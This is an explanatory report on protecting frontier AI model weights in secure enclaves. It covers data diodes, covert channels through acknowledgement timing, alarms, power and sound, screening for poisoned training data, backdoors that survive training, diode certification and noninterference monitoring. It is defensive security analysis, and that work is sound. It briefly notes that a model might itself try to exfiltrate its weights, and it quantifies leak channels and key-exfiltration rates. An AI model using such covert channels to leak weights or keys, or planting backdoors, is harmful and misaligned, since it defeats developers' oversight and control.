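Tampering with stored weights is relatively easy to detect and reverse. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash. The developer records the hash of the finished weights and recalculates it periodically. If the two don't match, the file has changed, and the developer restores a backup. This protection fails if an attacker can also alter the recorded hash or the backup, which is a good reason to keep both in a vault that accepts no data from the machines serving users.

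If poisoned training data puts a backdoor in a model, hashing the finished weights won't reveal it. The backdoor is already there when the developer records the hash, so later checks will match and every backup will contain the same backdoor.

Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the model at intervals during training, because hardware fails often, which Guo and Tomlinson write happens daily and sometimes hourly in the largest data centres. If poison entered late in a run, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before it arrived. If the poisoned documents were scattered through the whole dataset, as in the 250-document experiment, there may be no useful clean checkpoint. Graf and colleagues note that the developer may then need to retrain from scratch. Retraining fails unless the developer first finds the poisoned documents, because the new model will otherwise learn from them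 again.

Later training does undo some poisoning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. But the agents of Hu and colleagues also went through preference training, and their backdoor hardly weakened. A developer therefore can't assume that its normal training will undo the effects of poisoned data.

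Checkpoints also create a conflict between protecting secrecy and protecting integrity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint as both a means of recovery and a portable copy of the model. Keeping more checkpoints makes tampering easier to undo but gives attackers more copies to steal.

| Harm | How the developer might notice | Repair | What it can't undo |
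|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Unusual outgoing traffic, or the model turns up elsewhere | None | The thief keeps a working copy |
| Altered stored weights | The hash doesn't match | Restore a backup | Anything the altered model did in use |
| Poisoned training data | Somebody stumbles on the trigger, or an audit finds it | More clean training, or a new run without the poison | The cost of the run and anything the model did in use |
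| Sabotaged research | Other researchers can't reproduce the results | Repeat the work | Lost time, and decisions based on the results |

A rough formula shows how much depends on noticing. Suppose tampering does damage *d* per month, goes unnoticed for *T* months and costs *R* to repair. Suppose also that a stolen model does damage *s* per month for the *U* months in which it is still useful to the thief. The losses are then about

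tampering: *d* × *T* + *R*

theft: *s* × *U*.

Finding the problem early reduces *T* but not *U*, so theft is irreversible in a way that tampering is not. *U* has a limit because a stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon will still be able to do so years later.

The advantage disappears if nobody notices the tampering. *T* then lasts as long as the model stays in use, and the model may gain thousands of customers in that time. People who consider theft the greater danger usually assume that they would discover sabotage fairly soon. That assumption is reasonable for a corrupted file but is a guess for a backdoor that leaves test scores unchanged.

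### What each harm needs from the network

Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows that a saboteur needs little from the network. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), its purpose was to reprogram the controllers that run industrial equipment and hide the changes from the operators. An earlier version, in circulation by November 2007, was designed to close valves in the plant, which would have seriously damaged the centrifuges. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that this version spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the software engineers use to program the controllers.

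According to Symantec, the security company that analyzed Stuxnet, its creators built it to act on its own because it had to spread on isolated networks. They could send it new code, which infected machines passed to each other, but not detailed commands. A one-way link pointing inward would have let the infected project file through, and the program could then have done its damage without sending any message back.

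Stuxnet's creators needed to know a lot about their target beforehand, and that knowledge had to get out somehow. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere (2012) describe a program nearly identical to Stuxnet but built for espionage, which they considered the precursor to another similar attack. Blocking outbound data can make precise sabotage harder by keeping the saboteur from studying the target first. It does much less against poisoned training data. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about the model's design or how the developer would train it.

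That attacker did need a connection later, though, because the malicious command had to fetch a program from the internet. The command would fail inside an enclave with a strict inward link, but it could still work on a customer's computer. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly faulty code would need no connection.

Espionage succeeds only if information reaches the spy. In 2021 the security company ESET published a survey of 17 malicious toolkits for spying on isolated networks, compiled from 15 years of cases. All 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows computers, SecurityWeek reported. The survey can't prove that such tools need a way to send information out, because it included only tools that had one. ESET's *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) defines the category as malware with a hidden offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker. The finding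 about USB drives is more useful, because a diode can't stop an attack carried on a drive.

Weights are hard to steal this way because they are so large. A drive that writes 100 megabytes a second needs almost three hours to copy a one-terabyte model. An employee who unknowingly plugs in an infected drive for one minute carries away 6 gigabytes, less than 1% of the model. Tools of this kind are much better suited to stealing documents and encryption keys. The model itself may also try to get the weights out, and Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat.

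### Screening what comes in

The SL5 draft deals with tampering mainly in the staging area, where automated detectors screen all outside data before it gets in. They check for poisoned training data, prompts meant to override a model's safeguards, and other input designed to mislead a model. They cover everything a model might read, including code, configuration files, images and sound. The thresholds are stricter for training data and infrastructure code.

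Data that fails screening goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. They also review data that the detectors couldn't clearly classify or process. The developer keeps examples of the attacks it catches and records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can rescan old data when detection improves. That record could be very important for repairing a model, since the developer might use it years later to find which documents had poisoned the model.

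Thiergart and colleagues don't claim this will stop a capable state. They call reliable detection "an open research problem" and say the best current defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They would require developers to fund research on detection, and they list whether it is achievable at all among the draft's open questions.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. If a filter catches a fraction *r* of poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker has to submit

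*N* = 250 / (1 − *r*).

A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must plant to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. Both filters help, but a state that can post comments automatically could still carry out the attack. Filters also flag innocent documents. If a filter wrongly flags one in a thousand documents in a dataset of 100 million, reviewers must check 100,000 innocent documents. At two minutes each, that is about a month's work for 20 people.

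The reviewers might not recognise the poisoned data anyway. Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents that looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine software fix, and stated that a certain file path called for a certain command. "59°" is unlikely to arouse suspicion either. Rewriting the data with another model helps against crude attacks. In tests by Graf and colleagues, it removed gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

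## How protecting secrecy changes the design

Power station engineers design everything around a data diode, from alarms to power supplies, to keep bad commands out. Several of those design choices would let secrets out of a weight enclave, so a developer that fears theft more than sabotage has to do more than reverse the diode.

### The end inside the enclave

In a plant with an outward link, the protected side holds the sending end. An attack can come in through that end only if it contains a detector that someone outside can shine light into. With an inward link, the enclave holds the receiving end, and the danger is that this end contains a light source that could send data out.

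The $70 diode leaves a possible path out of the enclave, because the receiving converter would now be inside the enclave and its transmitter still works behind the electrical tape. Story and den Besten write that the tape makes sending data back physically impossible. The tape is good enough for a test bench, but in an enclave an employee could peel it off and attach a fibre, and a hostile program could drive the transmitter with ordinary packets. At the converter's speed of a billion bits per second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take a little over two hours.

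The developer should therefore remove the transmitter from the receiver or buy a receiver built without one. The loop that gives the sender its own light can stay, because it is outside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want organisations to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. These inspections should include the receiver, since a thief could swap it for a lookalike that also transmits.

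Even the converters' status lights matter a little, because a hostile program could leak data by making them blink in a pattern. Story and den Besten watched these lights to check that their data was using the diode. Nobody outside the enclave should be able to see them.

### What an acknowledgement gives away

Ordinary transfer software keeps a copy of each message until the receiver acknowledges it, and resends the message if no acknowledgement comes. Across an inward link, the acknowledgement would have to leave the enclave. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) points out that messages from a low-security network to a high-security one are unreliable without acknowledgements, but that sending acknowledgements can be insecure.

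One fix is a filter that blocks everything except acknowledgements. The slides *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems* list this "ACK filter" among the simple solutions and note that it leaves a covert channel. Even if the filter strips all content from an acknowledgement, its arrival time still carries information.

Suppose an attacker has a program on each side, with a buffer between them that stores incoming messages. The program in the enclave stops collecting messages until the buffer is full. After that, the outside program gets an acknowledgement only when the inside program collects a message and makes room for another. The inside program waits τ between messages to signal a zero and 2τ to signal a one, and the outside program reads the bits by timing the acknowledgements.

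Let N(*k*) be the number of different signals that take a total time *k*. The last symbol in each took either τ or 2τ, so

N(*k*) = N(*k* − τ) + N(*k* − 2τ).

This is the Fibonacci rule, so N eventually grows by a factor of about 1.618 every τ, and the channel carries log₂(1.618)/τ, or about 0.69/τ, bits per second. Using longer delays as extra symbols raises the limit towards 1/τ. If the shortest delay is a millisecond, up to 1,000 bits can leak every second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second, while the weights would take centuries.

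Kang and Moskowitz designed the Pump, which Stevens later compared with the diode, to shrink this channel. The Pump is a trusted device with its own buffer. It stores each message from the low side, acknowledges it after a random delay, and delivers it to the high side separately.

The average delay in sending acknowledgements to the low side follows a moving average of the high side's recent response times. Much shorter delays would let the buffer fill and open the covert channel, while much longer ones would waste capacity. The delays follow an exponential distribution because it has no maximum. If there were a maximum, any longer wait would be an unmistakable signal from the high side.

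For a buffer of *n* messages and a minimum acknowledgement time O, Kang and Moskowitz estimate the worst-case leak at

1/(*n* × O) bits per unit of time,

compared with 1/O without the Pump. With O at one millisecond and room for 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. That is still enough to leak the key in 26 seconds. Stretching the theft of a key to a year would take a buffer of more than 120 million messages by the same formula. A real theft would probably go more slowly than the worst case, because the random delays would garble many of the bits. But the limit also rests partly on judgement. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse an attacker who signals only by shifting the moving average, though they believed the limit would still hold.

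A year later, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) explained in *Covert Channels* why a low rate is not enough. They describe a channel whose first bit takes one tick, the second two ticks, the third four, and so on. Its capacity, which measures the long-run rate, is zero, because *n* bits take 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. Yet it delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. They propose a "small message criterion" that judges a channel by how many bits can leak, in what time and how accurately. Accuracy matters for keys because a thief can guess the uncertain bits. If noise leaves 20 bits of a key uncertain, about a million combinations remain, which a computer can try quickly.

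Moskowitz and Kang conclude that many practical systems can never be entirely free of covert channels. They assume that the system needs acknowledgements. A strict inward link has no acknowledgements, so it closes the covert channel they would provide.

Acknowledgements are less dangerous on a plant's outward link than on an enclave's inward link. They enter the plant from the office, and if the hardware reduces each one to a bare pulse, it can't carry a false command or a poisoned file. The timing of the pulses could still pass instructions to a malicious program already in the plant, and somebody in the office could stall the transfer by withholding them. A plant might accept those risks. An enclave can't treat its outgoing pulses as harmless, because a few hundred of them are enough to leak a key.

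### Why encryption makes the secret smaller

Developers encrypt stored weights so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. If the encryption is strong, the encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage, with less protection than the system that decrypts them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

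This saves money, but anyone who copies the file from the cloud needs only the key to read it. The key can be written as 64 letters and digits, so it fits on a slip of paper, and a determined employee could memorise it. Changing the key later doesn't help, because the old key still opens the old copy.

An enclave designed for secrecy should therefore protect encrypted copies of the weights almost as carefully as unencrypted ones. Backups need the same care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat the protection of the weights altogether.

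An inward link also limits where the decryption key can be kept. The standard design decrypts the weights only in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read. The software there sends an external key service a signed proof of which code it is running. The service checks the proof and sends back the key, encrypted so that only that software can decrypt it. With a strict inward link, the proof can't get out, so the service never releases the key.

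The key service therefore has to move into the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss running it inside the trusted execution environment, and they read RAND's 2024 report as effectively requiring this at its two highest security levels. They warn that this is hard to engineer. However, it removes a weakness of the convenient alternative, a key service run by the cloud provider. With that alternative, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key service and keeping it offline except when the weights need decrypting.

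A plant mainly needs to know that data is genuine, and digital signatures provide that assurance. The plant checks a signature with a public key, which it doesn't have to hide. Whoever signs the plant's software must protect a secret key, but that key can be kept elsewhere.

### Replacing what gets lost

Without acknowledgements, the sender cannot detect lost packets. Story and den Besten sent a billion bits at a time through their diode to measure how often packets were lost and determine why.

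They expected some packet loss, but the fibre caused almost none of it. In their Linux tests, 99.99% of the missing packets had reached the receiving computer, which discarded them because its program was too slow to collect them. Of 18,484 failed transfers in 400,000 trials, only eight had another cause.

Sending more slowly sometimes made transfers less reliable. When the receiving program used the same thread (a sequence of instructions that runs one step at a time) to collect packets and write out the data, 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 million bits per second, compared with more than 99% at full speed. Using a separate thread for writing raised the success rate at the lower speed to 100%.

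They also tested three existing programs, with 10,000 transfers for each setting:

| Program | Protection against loss | Transfers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% |
| UDPcast | None | 77% to 83%, depending on speed |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets | 100% at up to 750 million bits per second |
| lidi | 2% extra repair data, its default | 99.29% |
| lidi | 50% extra repair data | 100% |

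Because packets tended to disappear in clusters, a copy sent right after the original would often be lost too. So pydiode sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block.

By a standard statistical rule, 10,000 transfers without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. Ten terabytes of training data would take 80,000 transfers of this size, so up to about 24 could fail. A training run can tolerate a few missing documents, but a software release with a missing piece will fail its signature check.

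The receiver can at least detect a failure. pydiode ends each transfer with a hash of everything it sent, and the receiving computer compares this with a hash of what arrived. In a plant, office staff who find a gap can telephone the control room and ask for the data again. Staff in an enclave would have to send that request out, which creates the covert channel that Stevens warned about. If hostile software writes a list that marks each of 1,000 files as received or missing, the list can carry 1,000 bits, enough for three encryption keys. Sending everything several times on a fixed schedule is safer. If something is still missing, a person can ask for a whole batch again, which reveals very little.

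Some failures need a person on site. After a failed transfer, lidi's receiving program never stopped by itself, and a UDPcast receiver once ran for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet.

An inward link also puts the receiving program inside the enclave, where a flaw could let an attacker do damage. Smaller programs are easier to check for flaws. pydiode has 1,887 lines of code and needs only Python's standard library, while lidi has 3,592 lines and relies on outside components with another 887,355. lidi is faster, but pydiode may be the better choice for an enclave because it has less code to check.

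### Logs, alarms and the people who read them

With a strict inward link, the people who read the enclave's logs have to work inside it, which is expensive. Under the SL5 draft, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the secure area unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes more than eight full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The draft also bans microphones, cameras and video conferencing in the area, so a specialist elsewhere can't see their screens to advise them. The link can still bring in new detection rules and warnings about current attacks, but staff can't send a suspicious file out for analysis.

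Alarms are harder to confine because somebody outside may have to respond. The draft adopts government rules that require guards to respond to an intrusion alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Fire alarms have to reach the fire brigade. Neither kind of alarm needs a connection to the computers that hold weights, so the developer can wire them separately.

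An alarm raised by software on those computers, however, could leak secrets. If a hostile program could choose once a minute whether to sound the alarm, the pattern would reveal a 256-bit key in a little over four hours. Somebody would notice an alarm that kept ringing, but a status light that turns from green to amber might attract less attention. Such alarms should go to the staff inside, who can decide what to tell people outside.

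### Management ports, radio waves and power cables

Network equipment usually has a port through which administrators change its settings. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes a later version of the Pump that has a separate connection for this. The administrator must have clearance for the high side's data, because the administrator's workstation has access to the state of every connection.

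A diode's proxy computers raise a similar problem, because a single management station that controls the proxies on both sides joins the two networks and defeats the diode. Each side needs its own station, and the enclave's station must stay inside the enclave. A backup line to another site would also bypass the diode, and it would carry the model weights. Under the SL5 draft, copies that large travel on encrypted drives.

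Staff at a plant have to close every path that could bring in a command, and such a path works only if something inside listens and responds. Data can leave through anything that varies with what the computers are doing and that somebody outside can measure. Processors draw more power when they are busy, so a hostile program could signal through the power cable by alternating between heavy work and idleness. Circuits also give off faint radio waves. Ordinary laptops can send each other hundreds of bits per second as sound that people nearby don't notice.

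A power station can mostly ignore what its machines give off, apart from any wireless device that also receives. Thiergart and colleagues want enclaves to block it by several means:

- shielding the building against radio signals and putting the machines that process weights in shielded racks
- conditioning the power supply so that outsiders can't analyse what the computers do
- using wired equipment only, with every wireless function removed or disabled
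- running cables that leave the secure area through hardened or alarmed conduit

The last rule also covers encrypted enclave traffic, which goes further than the usual government standard. The draft leaves open how much shielding the racks need and how to isolate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems shared by several secure areas. These gaps are a problem for AI data centres, which need enormous amounts of power and cooling.

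Most of these channels are far too slow to leak a terabyte. At 300 bits per second, sound would take more than 800 years to carry that much data, but less than a second to carry a key. The case for shielding therefore depends heavily on how the developer stores its keys and encrypted copies. If no encrypted copy ever leaves the enclave and no program can read the keys, a slow leak gives a thief much less, though short descriptions of training methods could still get out.

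### Failing safely

A diode that loses power carries no data in either direction, which is safe for both secrecy and integrity. But the two aims call for different responses from the protected system after the link fails.

If its link to the office fails, a plant should keep running, or shut down in an orderly way, under the control of the people on site. It can go without sending readings for a while, but it must not start accepting outside commands as a substitute. An enclave should stop sending when a fault occurs. If it has a guard or an outbound cap, the fault must cut the outgoing line rather than remove the check. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to the encryption devices between sites, but their draft doesn't specify how to provide spares so that one broken device doesn't cut off a site.

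The Pump's handling of failures slightly weakens secrecy. When the power fails or the high side disconnects, the Pump immediately sends every acknowledgement in its queue without the random delays. A hostile program in the enclave could disconnect on purpose, and its partner outside could work out exactly when from the sudden burst. Each disconnection would leak only a little, and the Pump would log it. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet studied the Pump's weaknesses during error handling. Discarding the queued acknowledgements would probably be safer. In the original 1993 design, the low side would then resend the unacknowledged messages, and the Pump would recognise duplicates by their numbers.

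The SL5 draft also allows chips that detect tampering to take the more drastic step of erasing the sensitive data they hold. Erasing the keys stops a thief who has opened the chip, but it also stops the enclave from using its own weights until somebody restores the keys. A saboteur could trigger the erasure for that reason. The developer therefore needs a spare key, which is one more short secret to protect. For sensitive operations, the draft suggests splitting a secret so that no one person knows all of it, and the same method would work for the spare key.

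| Design choice | Outward link, to keep attacks out | Inward link, to keep secrets in |
|---|---|---|
| Protected end of the link | No detector that outsiders can reach | No working transmitter, taped or not |
| Acknowledgements | A bare pulse may be tolerable | None, or a Pump and an accepted leak |
| Lost data | Office staff ask the plant to resend | Repeat everything on a schedule |
| Receiving software | In the office | In the enclave, so keep it short |
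| Cryptography | Mainly signatures, checked with public keys | Hidden keys, with encrypted copies also kept inside |
| Logs and alarms | An outside centre can read them | Cleared staff read them inside; fire and intruder alarms use separate wiring |
| Management and backups | Management stays inside; backups can leave over the link | Management stays inside; backups leave on encrypted drives |
| Radio, sound and power lines | Minor, unless something inside listens | Possible exits, so shield and filter them |
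| Failure | Keep the process safe and refuse outside commands | Stop all output and, if somebody tampers, erase the keys |

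## How protecting secrecy changes the evidence of security

A developer that has built its enclave still has to convince others, such as its board, a regulator or a government, that it works. For the diode, it can buy a certified product. The maker writes a security target, a document describing what the product does, which threats it counters and what the customer has to take care of. An independent laboratory checks the product against that document under the Common Criteria, an international standard for such evaluations, and a certification body confirms the result.

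Evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1, the most basic, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A plus sign marks extra requirements. A higher level gives more confidence in the claims the maker wrote down but doesn't broaden them.

### One device, two uses

*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes a Dutch diode with no software, memory or settings that passes data from an upstream port to a downstream port. It gives two familiar examples of the diode's use, with a secret network downstream or an industrial plant upstream. The secret network relies only on the confidentiality claim and the plant only on the integrity claim, but the hardware is identical and always provides both protections.

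A certificate for this diode therefore does not show which way round a customer has installed it. A developer that connected it backwards would have an EAL7+ certified device that could carry model weights out of the building at up to 10 billion bits per second. An inspector can check the direction by counting fibres, because the upstream port takes two and the downstream port takes one. With an inward link, the single fibre should run to the enclave.

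The security targets for three other diodes also mention both uses, but the makers list different threats and leave different jobs to the customer:

| Diode | Level | Threats the maker lists | What the customer must ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Fox | EAL7+ | Data passes backwards, harming secrecy downstream or integrity upstream | No other kind of connection, physical protection, power that the downstream network can't control |
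| Arbit | EAL7+ | Information leaks back from the receiving side | A well-trained installer, physical protection, a steady power supply |
| Waterfall WF-600 | EAL4+ | A leak from the receiving side, or an attack on either side from the other | No other connection, controlled access, trustworthy staff, a filter on incoming data |
| OPSWAT NetWall | EAL4+ | The same as Waterfall, plus exposure of the sending network's addresses | No other connection, controlled access, trustworthy staff |

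Arbit (2025) suggests using its diode to export logs from a nuclear plant, but the only asset it lists is information on the receiving side, and the only threat it lists is that this information leaks back to the sending side. A plant operator worries about a false command taking the same path. Blocking all data on that path should stop the command too, but the operator has to infer this because the paper states no integrity objective.

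The makers also differ in how they address malicious data that travels in the permitted direction, which is the main danger to an enclave with an inward link. Waterfall Security's *WF-600 Waterfall-Security Unidirectional Security Gateway Security Target* (2025) lists this threat and argues that one-way flow stops most online attacks, because they need feedback from the target. To stop the remaining attacks, the customer has to filter incoming data so that it can't harm the receiving network. Waterfall's own software does some of this filtering, but the laboratory didn't evaluate that software. Fernández Otero's *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (2024) lists the same threat but doesn't require a filter. Its argument relies on the lack of feedback and on the diode starting up safely.

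Stuxnet needed no feedback to do its damage, so that argument is weak against a well-prepared saboteur. Any of these four products gives a developer good evidence that data can't flow out of the enclave through the diode, but very little evidence about whether incoming data is safe.

### Conditions on the certificate

Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that only their diodes connect the two networks, and that all the diodes point the same way. Waterfall Security and Fernández Otero also assume their product is the only connection. An enclave with one link in each direction breaks these assumptions, so the developer would need separate evidence for the pair of links, including the guard and the screening computer. Arbit doesn't assume this, but it also claims less, since its objective covers only what happens inside the diode.

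Secrecy also depends on who controls the diode's power. The Fort Fox upstream port emits light as well as detecting it, so that it can establish a connection with the sender's equipment. If a program on the downstream network could switch the diode's power on and off, this light would blink, and somebody upstream could read the blinks as a message. The customer must therefore prevent the downstream network from controlling the power supply. Arbit's diode draws its power from the receiving equipment it plugs into, but its input port has no light source that could blink.

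The certification bodies stress these conditions. Ton (2023), in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, calls the Dutch diode "critically dependent" on its delivery process and its surroundings. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2026), makes its certificate for the Arbit diode valid only if the customer follows the installation guide and provides the specified environment. Arbit must hand the diode over in person. The certificate expires in February 2031 because new attack methods may appear, and BSI can revoke it earlier if somebody finds an exploitable flaw.

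Governments abroad also recognise a top-level certificate only in part. European governments have agreed to recognise it up to EAL4, and the wider international agreement stops at EAL2. An American AI developer can still read the German report and judge the work for itself.

### New Zealand's requirements

New Zealand sets the required quality of a diode by the classification of the more secret network. In its current manual, GCSB uses this table:

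| Classification of the high network | Diode required |
|---|---|
| RESTRICTED | EAL2, or evaluated against a protection profile (a standard set of requirements for a type of product) |
| CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET | "High assurance" |

The requirement rises in a single step. A TOP SECRET network needs the same grade of diode as a CONFIDENTIAL one, and the classification of the low network makes no difference. A diode between a foreign network and one that holds material for New Zealand eyes only must meet the requirement in the table and also reach at least EAL4.

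These grades depend only on secrecy. If a waterworks' control network is unclassified, the table has no row for it, however many people a false command could poison. A developer that used this method for its enclave would get a sensible answer about theft but no guidance on sabotage.

Products can also differ less than their EAL numbers suggest. Both EAL4+ diodes went through the advanced vulnerability analysis that EAL7 requires, which tests resistance to highly capable attackers. EAL7 mainly adds stricter evidence about the design, including a formal model of the security policy. That evidence is useful, but an EAL4+ rating doesn't by itself mean that testers attacked the diode less seriously.

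### Why watching one run can't show that a secret is safe

A file's hash changes if somebody alters the file, but not if somebody copies it, because copying leaves the original unchanged. To detect copying, an investigator has to look for the copy, or for signs that information about the file went somewhere else.

Signs of a leak can be hard to recognise. Suppose an enclave sends four answers with delays of 3, 5, 3 and 3 milliseconds. The delays may be ordinary variation, or a hostile program may be using them to encode the start of an encryption key. The record of that one run looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the investigator needs to know what the delays would have been with a different key.

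The Bell-LaPadula rules restrict which files a program may read and write. Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* point out that the model describes ways to prevent illegal information flows without defining what it means for no illegal flow to occur. Goguen and Meseguer supplied a definition, called noninterference, in 1982. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says that one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second later sees.

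*A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) puts this as a comparison between runs. Take any two runs, *t* and *u*, that may have different secrets but have the same input otherwise. An observer must not be able to tell them apart:

if Input(*t*) = Input(*u*), then Observed(*t*) = Observed(*u*).

"Observed" has to include the timing of messages as well as their content. The condition has to hold for every such pair of runs the system could produce, including runs that never happen.

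Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements of this kind. An ordinary property classifies each run of a system as acceptable or unacceptable. "Every program that entered had a valid signature" is an ordinary property because an auditor can check it against the record of one run. A hyperproperty, such as noninterference, applies to the whole set of runs that a system can produce.

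Integrity has hyperproperties too. Showing that nothing a stranger writes can influence the model also requires a comparison between runs, and is just as hard. In practice, though, people who protect integrity can often use a simpler test, such as checking a signature or a hash. There are fewer substitutes for secrecy, and the best are to show that nothing leaves or that only a limited amount does, since an observer can check either without knowing what the data means.

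Software can compare recorded runs automatically. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues built monitors that examine several runs in parallel or one after another. A monitor for an ordinary property can usually discard a run after checking it. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor for a hyperproperty has to compare new runs with old ones, so its log keeps growing. It can detect two recorded runs that contradict each other, but it can't check runs that never took place.

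Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, fill some of that gap with artificial runs. Whoever writes the requirement also supplies a function that constructs these runs, and the monitor compares the real runs with the constructed ones. The monitor can then check more requirements, but someone has to know how to construct a suitable run.

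Another approach is to enforce noninterference instead of checking for it. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes secure multi-execution, which runs a program several times at different security levels. The copy that produces the public output never receives the secret, so the output can't depend on it.

That won't work for the weights of a model that answers questions, because a copy without the weights can't answer. The answers depend on the weights by design, so an enclave that serves outsiders can't satisfy noninterference for its weights. It could satisfy noninterference for its encryption keys, since changing a key shouldn't change any answer. A developer therefore needs evidence that the enclave limits how much data can leave, to protect the weights, and separate evidence that the data that leaves doesn't depend on the keys.

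### Looking for covert channels

A covert-channel analysis starts with a list of everything a program inside the enclave can change and someone outside can observe. For each item, the analyst estimates how many bits per second it could carry, as Kang and Moskowitz did for the Pump's acknowledgements.

For physical channels, the estimate can be based on measurements. The laboratory that tested the Dutch diode used a vector network analyser, which measures how much of a signal gets from one point to another. Ton reports that the testers measured how much a signal from the downstream receiver weakened before it reached the power-supply connections. The public report doesn't give the figure.

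A faint signal can still carry some information. By Shannon's formula, the most that a noisy channel can carry is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *r*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and *r* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Suppose that *B* is a billion hertz and the signal is ten billion times weaker than the noise. The limit is then about 0.14 bits per second, or 12,500 bits a day, enough for 48 encryption keys. A real attacker would probably get far less, because approaching the limit takes elaborate coding and precise timing. But the example shows why a measurement supports a claim of "at most this much" better than a claim of "nothing".

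The analysis also covers only what is on the list, so if nobody thinks of the cooling pumps, the report will contain no estimate for them.

### Trying to steal something

In an exfiltration test, the developer puts a file of random data in the enclave as a stand-in for the weights, gives testers control of a machine there, and asks them to get the file out. If they succeed, the developer learns that a route exists, that it can carry data at least as fast as the testers moved the file, and whether anyone noticed. If they fail, the developer learns only that those testers failed with the methods they tried.

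The laboratory spent ten days testing the Dutch diode, all of it on what Ton calls perturbation attacks, in which testers disturb a device to make it misbehave. That may be enough for a box with three ports and no software, but an enclave has thousands of machines, and a state could spend years looking for a way out. Packets get lost more or less by accident, so thousands of successful transfers are evidence that the next one will succeed. But repeating the same security test helps little, because an attacker will deliberately choose a method that the testers missed.

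Testers can also apply the two-run definition to keys. They run the enclave twice with the same weights, prompts and random numbers but a different encryption key, then compare every outgoing bit and its timing. A consistent difference reveals a leak. Timings also vary slightly by chance, so the testers need many repetitions to tell a leak from noise. Even if they find no difference, the result covers only the keys they tried, and a hostile program might leak a key only after a trigger that never appears in the test.

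Integrity tests have the same weakness against unknown flaws, but their results are easier to interpret because a tester who submits an altered program can check afterwards whether it is in the enclave.

### Proving it mathematically

A formal proof is particularly valuable for secrecy because it can cover every possible run at once, including runs with secrets and triggers that no tester would think of. However, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, so it is useful only if the model matches what the builders installed, including any forgotten cable beside the diode.

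Proofs are also much easier for simple systems. After its first evaluation, Arbit reported that its diode was one of only two IT products with an EAL7+ certificate. Nobody could realistically prove a similar result about all the software that trains or runs a frontier model. The practical course is to prove properties of a few small parts that the rest of the enclave can't bypass, which is also the idea behind the verified protocols in RAND's design.

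### Evidence that no more than N bits leave per day

This claim suits an enclave with an outbound cap. Suppose the developer sets the cap at 1 Mb/s. N is then 86.4 billion bits, and stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least 93 days. The developer could build the case as follows.

1. **Define what counts.** The total has to include every enclave that holds the same weights. It also has to include drives, or the developer must state openly that it covers only what leaves without somebody carrying it. A single one-terabyte drive would use up 93 days' allowance.

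2. **Find every exit.** Inspectors trace each cable, check which way each diode points and look for hidden transmitters. Analysts then estimate the most that sound, radio waves and power lines could carry. These estimates can be rough if the aim is to protect the weights. Unplanned leaks of 10,000 bits per second would add only 1% to the total.

3. **Deal with timing.** A meter that counts bits will miss information in the timing of messages. If a hostile program can choose the millisecond at which each of 10,000 daily answers leaves, the timing alone can carry about 145,000 bits. That hardly matters beside 86.4 billion, but it would matter under a much tighter cap. The developer can close this channel by sending blocks of a fixed size on a fixed schedule, with padding when there is nothing to send.

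4. **Prove that the limiter works.** The limiter should be a small circuit with no settings that the enclave's computers can change. Engineers prove that its design never passes more than the permitted number of blocks, and inspectors check that the installed circuit matches the design.

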